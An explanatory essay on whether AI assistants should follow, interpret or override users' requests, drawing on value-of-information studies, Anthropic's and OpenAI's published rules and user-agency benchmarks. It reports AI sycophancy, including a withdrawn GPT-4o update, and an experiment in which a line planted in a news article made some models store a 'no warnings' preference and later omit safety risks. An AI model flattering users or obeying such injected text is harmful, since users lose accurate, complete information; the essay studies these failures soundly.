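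Reversibility can matter more than asking. Suppose the traveller could exchange an unsuitable car for the horse at a total cost of 2. A wrong guess would then leave her with 4 instead of −5, and delivering the car unasked would yield 8.2 on average, more than asking even if her answer were perfectly reliable. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI assistant that takes reversibility into account. When simulated users could correct its answers afterwards, it asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. In simulated cooking tasks where it couldn't count on corrections, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' unstated preferences, about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked.

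An assistant that rewrites a paragraph can undo the change in a second, but a dealer who leaves a car in someone's yard has given her a problem, even if he promises to collect it. He should get her agreement before the trial and take the car back at his own expense. Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut can't identify the day an email refers to, it opens the calendar at the likely week and leaves the rest to the user.

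### When mistakes are serious

Suppose an unsuitable car would ruin the traveller, so that it is worth −50 to her instead of −5. Delivering a car unasked is now worth −8 on average, and the dealer would have to be 90 per cent sure it suited her before it beat the horse. Her answer must also be more reliable, with *q* above about 0.85, for asking her and acting on it to beat supplying the horse. With this much at stake, a trial may be worth considerable trouble.

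Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that whether to ask depends on how ambiguous the request is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much the question burdens the user. They define the value of a question as the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. Their rule is to ask when this value exceeds the burden. In the original example, a reliable answer is worth 8.8 − 5.5 = 3.3 to the traveller, well above the burden of 1. They tested the rule on AI agents in tasks that included guessing an animal, where a correct answer scored 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it scored 10. Across all the tasks, the rule matched or beat the best alternatives, including asking until the agent reached a fixed level of confidence, in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed level is a poor guide because diagnosing a disease requires much more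 confidence than guessing an animal.

Sometimes the request itself is dangerous. If the horse a buyer wants is likely to throw her, she may be better off on average with almost anything else. But the dealer can also refuse to sell it. She then keeps her money and can go to another dealer, whereas if he sells her a substitute, her money goes on his view of what is good for her. If he fears for her safety and can't persuade her, refusing is usually better than substituting, unless he is the only person who can supply something she needs.

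### When users differ

A factory that makes one model for thousands of buyers can't question each of them. The 70 per cent might then mean that 70 buyers in every 100 would be better off with B. If the factory makes only B, each of those 70 gains 6 compared with A, and each of the other 30 loses 11. The total gain of 420 exceeds the total loss of 330, but each person who loses has a stronger complaint than any single person who gains. If the factory can afford to make both, it should let people choose.

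A builder who makes both must still decide which should be the default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied an American company that at first required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher under that rule than after the company began enrolling only those who signed up. Carroll and colleagues argue that a default works well when most people would want the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows better than they do what is best for them. They argue that making people choose is better when needs vary widely and people tend to put off decisions. They cite research on automatic enrolment in which about three-quarters of participants at first kept both the default savings rate and the default investments. If a default suits 70 per cent of people, many of the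 other 30 per cent may therefore keep it too.

People who have to share one product can't each choose their own. If half a village wants a fast road and the other half wants a quiet one, the builder can tell them what he thinks each side would value, but he has no authority to choose for them. The village should decide by a procedure that both sides can accept.

### When other people bear the cost

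Suppose the traveller would gain 6 units by having a car instead of the horse, but the car would do 7 units of harm to the farmers along her road by raising dust and frightening animals. The car would then be worse overall. If the harm were only 3 units, the car would be better overall, but the farmers would still be harmed for her convenience. However well informed she is, she can accept a risk only for herself, not for them.

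The dealer therefore has to consider harm to others separately from what she would value. He can look for a version that raises less dust, or refuse the sale if the harm is serious. He isn't being paternalistic if he limits the car's speed for the farmers' sake and tells her so. He should also count the harm her horse would do to them. The same distinction applies to defaults. Carroll and colleagues note that planners might choose a default to promote a social goal such as organ donation. Such a default may be justified by the lives it saves, but the planners shouldn't present it as their best guess at what each person wants.

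### When she has heard the case and says no

If the traveller listens to the dealer and still chooses the horse, her refusal is evidence that the car would not suit her. Suppose her answers are right 90 per cent of the time. A dealer who was 70 per cent sure that the car would suit her should now be only 21 per cent sure, and by this calculation he should supply the horse. But a dealer who began 95 per cent sure would still be 68 per cent sure, which is above the threshold for delivering the car, so by the same calculation he should override her refusal.

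He has reasons to distrust the calculation even on its own terms. He chose the 95 per cent, the 10 and the −5 himself, and he may profit from the car. He has also left out the possibility that she finds out he ignored her and never trusts him or his advice again.

People also seem to care about making their own decisions. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that the large majority of people in their experiments valued the right to decide beyond any practical benefit it brought them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) found the same in France and Japan, and the only significant motive it found was a desire for self-reliance, rather than for power or for independence from others. The dealer could add the loss of this right to his table. In the original example, if the traveller's loss from not deciding is greater than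 0.9, the unasked car becomes worse than the horse.

But her right to decide limits which options the dealer may consider. If it were just another number in the table, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Were the car worth 30 to her, he could subtract something for the insult and deliver it anyway. In Groll's terms, a dealer who only gives her will a high score has not let it settle the matter. Once she has understood the offer and refused it, he may sell her the horse or decline the sale, but he may not deliver the car, however sure he is that she would come to love it.

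## How do AI developers answer the question for assistants?

The developers of an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions and carries out tasks, have to decide in advance what to do for millions of people they will never meet, whereas a dealer can decide with the customer in front of him. Two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published their answers.

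The philosopher Iason Gabriel set out the options in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which lists six things an AI system could follow. Suppose a tenant whose heating has been broken for a week tells her assistant at midnight to email her landlord that she is moving out on Friday. Each of Gabriel's options could lead the assistant to do something different:

| What the assistant follows | What it might do |
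|---|---|
| *Instructions*: what she tells it to do | Send the email as dictated |
| *Intentions*: what she means by it | Press the landlord to fix the heating, if that was all the threat was for |
| *Revealed preferences*: what her behaviour shows she prefers | Save a draft, because she usually deletes the angry emails she writes at night |
| *Informed preferences*: what she would want if she were rational and informed | Leave out the threat, because breaking the lease would cost her two months' rent |
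| *Interests*: what is objectively best for her | Look for a healthier flat, whether or not she wants to move |
| *Values*: what is morally right, as she or society defines it | Consider the landlord too, and leave out a false accusation against him |

Gabriel pointed out that even a well-informed person can want something cruel, and that what is best for one person can be bad for others. He therefore favoured values, and because people disagree about those, he thought developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. But an assistant can follow more than one item on the list. It can treat the tenant's instructions as evidence of her intentions, and the landlord's interests as a limit on what it will do for her.

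### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, published on January 21, 2026. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider what a person immediately wants, the goal behind it, any unstated standards the answer should meet, and the person's autonomy and wellbeing. They say Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the one a programmer asked about, it should mention the second bug but need not fix it.

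OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first released in 2024 and last revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as the company's models take more consequential actions, they must understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: care, honesty and transparency, support for human agency, keeping harm to a minimum, and being faithful to what people intend.

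In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the OpenAI passage that comes closest to the faster-horses problem. In it, OpenAI rejects both literal obedience and aiming for immediate approval, because a model that does either will fail users in situations they didn't anticipate. But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so and help the user think it over. It must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made, which is the mistake Berlin objected to.

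The two companies largely agree on autonomy. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it thinks unwise, Askell and colleagues want it to voice its concerns and then do it the user's way. If someone wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should generally lean towards letting them decide. Both companies' rules are therefore close to Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of obedience.

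Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on wellbeing. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, and to encourage only the kinds of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may be better off with a lesson. OpenAI puts more emphasis on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz regrets that the revision removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and thinks it widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. A model with good character may cope better with cases that nobody foresaw, but its behavior will be harder for users to predict.

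Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. The tenant's midnight email is fairly easy, since the assistant should mention the two months' rent, ask whether she still wants to send the email, and send it if she does. The case would be harder if she had told the assistant the week before never to let her email the landlord when she was angry. She gave both instructions, and a general rule about helping her reflect doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow.

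Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI said its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

### Requirements that users leave out

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that operate a web browser for someone. They took 74 tasks, such as ordering food or booking a stay, from existing tests and had an AI model play 44 imaginary users, from students to retired people. These users put the tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding new ones. The assistants saw only what the user wrote but could ask up to five questions per task.

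When nine models received the original instructions, they met 69 per cent of the requirements on average. When the imaginary users made the requests, the models met 44 per cent, and for older users only 40 per cent. The assistants asked 609 questions, or about one for every five attempts. Only 24 per cent of those questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

Asking more questions would not have solved the whole problem. In 60 per cent of the cases that lost points, the assistant acted on something the user had mentioned but got it wrong. Li and colleagues required one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, to ask a question, but this was not enough to make up the loss. Another 11 per cent of these cases were not really failures, because the assistant had stopped where the user told it to. In one, a retired user hiring someone through a freelancing site wanted to confirm a fixed price before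 any offer went out. The assistant stopped before sending the offer and failed the test, but the user rated it five out of five.

Even when assistants completed everything in the original instructions, the imaginary users gave them the top rating only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when the assistants had been given the original request. The same AI model played the users and gave the ratings, so real people might leave different things out of their requests and judge the results differently. Still, the study gives a good reason not to judge an assistant only by whether it finishes the task as its tester wrote it.

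### A preference for short answers

Many assistants keep notes about a user and apply them to later conversations. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested how these notes affect the information people receive. The test covered 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety, each with two or three points that the user needed to know. Five models answered the same questions with different notes about the user in memory. For the 20 decisions that depended on the user's priorities, Cahyono also recorded whether the model picked an option without explaining the trade-off.

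| Model | Missed a critical point, no preference stored | Missed one, with "Prefers short, simple answers" stored | Chose for the user, with the same preference stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

With the preference stored, 78 to 96 per cent of the answers that missed a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing. Someone who wants short answers is probably tired of padding. Like the boatbuilder who wanted no advice about her paint, she hasn't asked not to be warned of danger.

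The preference an assistant follows may not be the user's own. Cahyono asked the models to summarize a news article containing one line addressed to AI assistants. Afterwards, Gemini and DeepSeek always saved a note that the user preferred very short answers and did not want warnings. They then missed a critical point in 93 and 84 per cent of later answers, respectively, and chose for the user in 80 and 95 per cent of the decisions that depended on her priorities. Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna were unaffected. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini replied, "Under an eave or awning", and left out the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning. A short answer could still have included a warning, since Gemini once included the one about distance in 23 words when the stored note asked only for brevity.

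Telling the models never to leave out important information mostly made them state that they had left something out. In a test where the user was anxious and asked for a simple answer, Gemini still omitted a critical point 58 per cent of the time, down from 68. Most models did better when they listed what the user must know before they were given the notes about her, and only then shortened the answer. This method also cut the share of decisions that DeepSeek made for the user from 60 to 15 per cent.

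Two other AI models graded the answers, and Cahyono was the only person who reviewed the scenarios, which were written to include a risk, so the percentages don't measure how often assistants leave out warnings in ordinary use. But comparing the answers with and without the note provides strong evidence that using a preference inferred in one conversation can do harm in another. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's new rules, its models should not overgeneralize from what they know about a user, which is the right principle.

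An assistant with a fuller record of someone's life might make better inferences. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) is about inferring people's motives from their activity. If the tenant has spent three evenings looking at flats, an assistant might conclude that she means what she said about Friday, but she could have been looking at them to calm down. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a longer record wouldn't establish her goals by itself. The record would be more useful for choosing what to ask her, such as whether she has found somewhere to go.

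Leaving decisions to the user involves more than asking questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, tested whether assistants ask clarifying questions, correct misinformation, encourage learning and leave important decisions to users, among other things. It found low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at not manipulating users' values, so a single overall score can hide a serious fault. Developers have since replaced the models tested, but the separate measures remain useful.

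### When approval misleads

Developers have traditionally trained assistants partly on people's ratings. People say which of two answers they prefer, the developer trains a second model to predict these preferences, and the assistant learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, this training can teach the assistant *sycophancy*, which means flattering or agreeing with users to please them, even when that makes its answers less accurate.

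In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's own Model Spec prohibited this, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The problem has lasted, and on October 29, 2026, the day OpenAI revised the Spec, it also changed the GPT-6 model in its free and cheapest plans to use less flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

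Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in two experiments with about 1,600 participants in total (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either tended to take their side or did not. Those with the sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers assigned people to an assistant at random, so the difference can't be due to more stubborn people choosing the sycophantic one. Some participants may have been in the right, but the sycophantic assistant took their side whether or not they were.

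Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a broader problem, disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. An AI system rated each conversation for its potential to cause this. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and the assistant wrote complete messages for them, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Some users later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

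The severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. The share was lower than usual when there were signs that people had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

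These ratings don't show that disempowerment caused the approval. People who ask for a complete message may just be grateful to get one, and few users rate their conversations. Sharma and colleagues also accept that people may have a lasting desire to defer, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself. Someone who hates writing and gets help with a sincere apology has lost nothing. Still, a company can't use a thumbs-up to rule out this kind of harm. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably rule it out either, since it sometimes scored the more disempowering of two answers higher.

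This is a stronger version of the problem with the breeder who delivers a car and waits for thanks. The assistant helps shape the opinion the user judges it by, and she may rate it within seconds, before she has sent the message or seen the reply. A company would learn more by asking her a month later whether she was glad she sent the message, and by checking whichever of her new beliefs can be checked.

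### Roles, values and flourishing

If neither requests nor approval is a good enough guide, developers need some other standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor representation of what people value, partly because people's values can't all be measured on a single scale. It proposes that AI systems instead meet standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For example, a tutor shouldn't write a pupil's essay even if the pupil wants it, though writing for someone else is a speechwriter's job. Erickson's proposed digital fiduciary is another such role.

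This explains why the same request can deserve different responses better than a theory of preferences does. It also gives users some protection from an assistant that guesses at their deepest wishes, because a tutor can know what tutors owe their pupils without a theory of each pupil's whole life. But a general-purpose assistant may be a tutor one hour and a speechwriter the next. Users can often settle this by saying which they want, but a pupil who wants her essay written for her will naturally ask for a speechwriter rather than a tutor.

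*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman and colleagues, agrees that preferences are too limited a guide and recommends explicit, structured models of people's values. Such a model is supposed to distinguish lasting values from passing wants. It might record that the tenant values standing up for herself, separately from her wish tonight to frighten her landlord. The assistant could then help her write a firm letter. Edelman and colleagues want both institutions and AI systems to use these models.

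In an earlier project, Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe tried to collect values in this form from 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed the participants about what an AI should consider when it answers divisive questions, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. The participants then judged which values were wiser than others in that situation. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well. This shows that people will accept such a process, but not that an assistant would treat them better as a result. For an individual user, the main attraction of an explicit model is that she can read and correct it, which she can't do with an inference hidden in a program. But Cahyono's experiment is a warning about how an assistant might act on one wrong line in the model.

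*Positive Alignment* proposes that AI should aim at human flourishing. The evidence on sycophancy partly supports this, since an assistant can please people and break no obvious rule while leaving them worse off. But people disagree about what a flourishing life is. Sharma and colleagues, who worry a great deal about what assistants do to their users, think that people must discover their values for themselves. In their view, an AI risks disempowering users, "however well-intentioned" it is, if it replaces their value judgements with its own. Their view is compatible with *Positive Alignment* only if the assistant helps people pursue their own idea of flourishing.

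A further problem is that nobody chose Anthropic or OpenAI to decide what a good life is. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI writes the rules and sets the limits, other developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Users can override many of the defaults, but not OpenAI's limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers openness as a partial answer, so that the public can read, inspect and debate the rules. That chance to comment is worth having, but it doesn't give users a share in the decision. Writing about Anthropic's constitution, Lawfare asked whether outside examiners would have "meaningful authority" to amend it.

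I think this objection is right about authority, but companies still have to take some view of what is good for people. An assistant has to answer the question about the generator somehow, and leaving out the warning about carbon monoxide is as much a choice as including it. Gabriel's search for principles that people with different beliefs can accept helps here, because almost everyone wants to know that a generator could poison them. A company needs very little authority to have its assistant tell the tenant about the two months' rent, but it would need far more to have the assistant steer her towards forgiving her landlord because its staff believe that people who forgive lead better lives.
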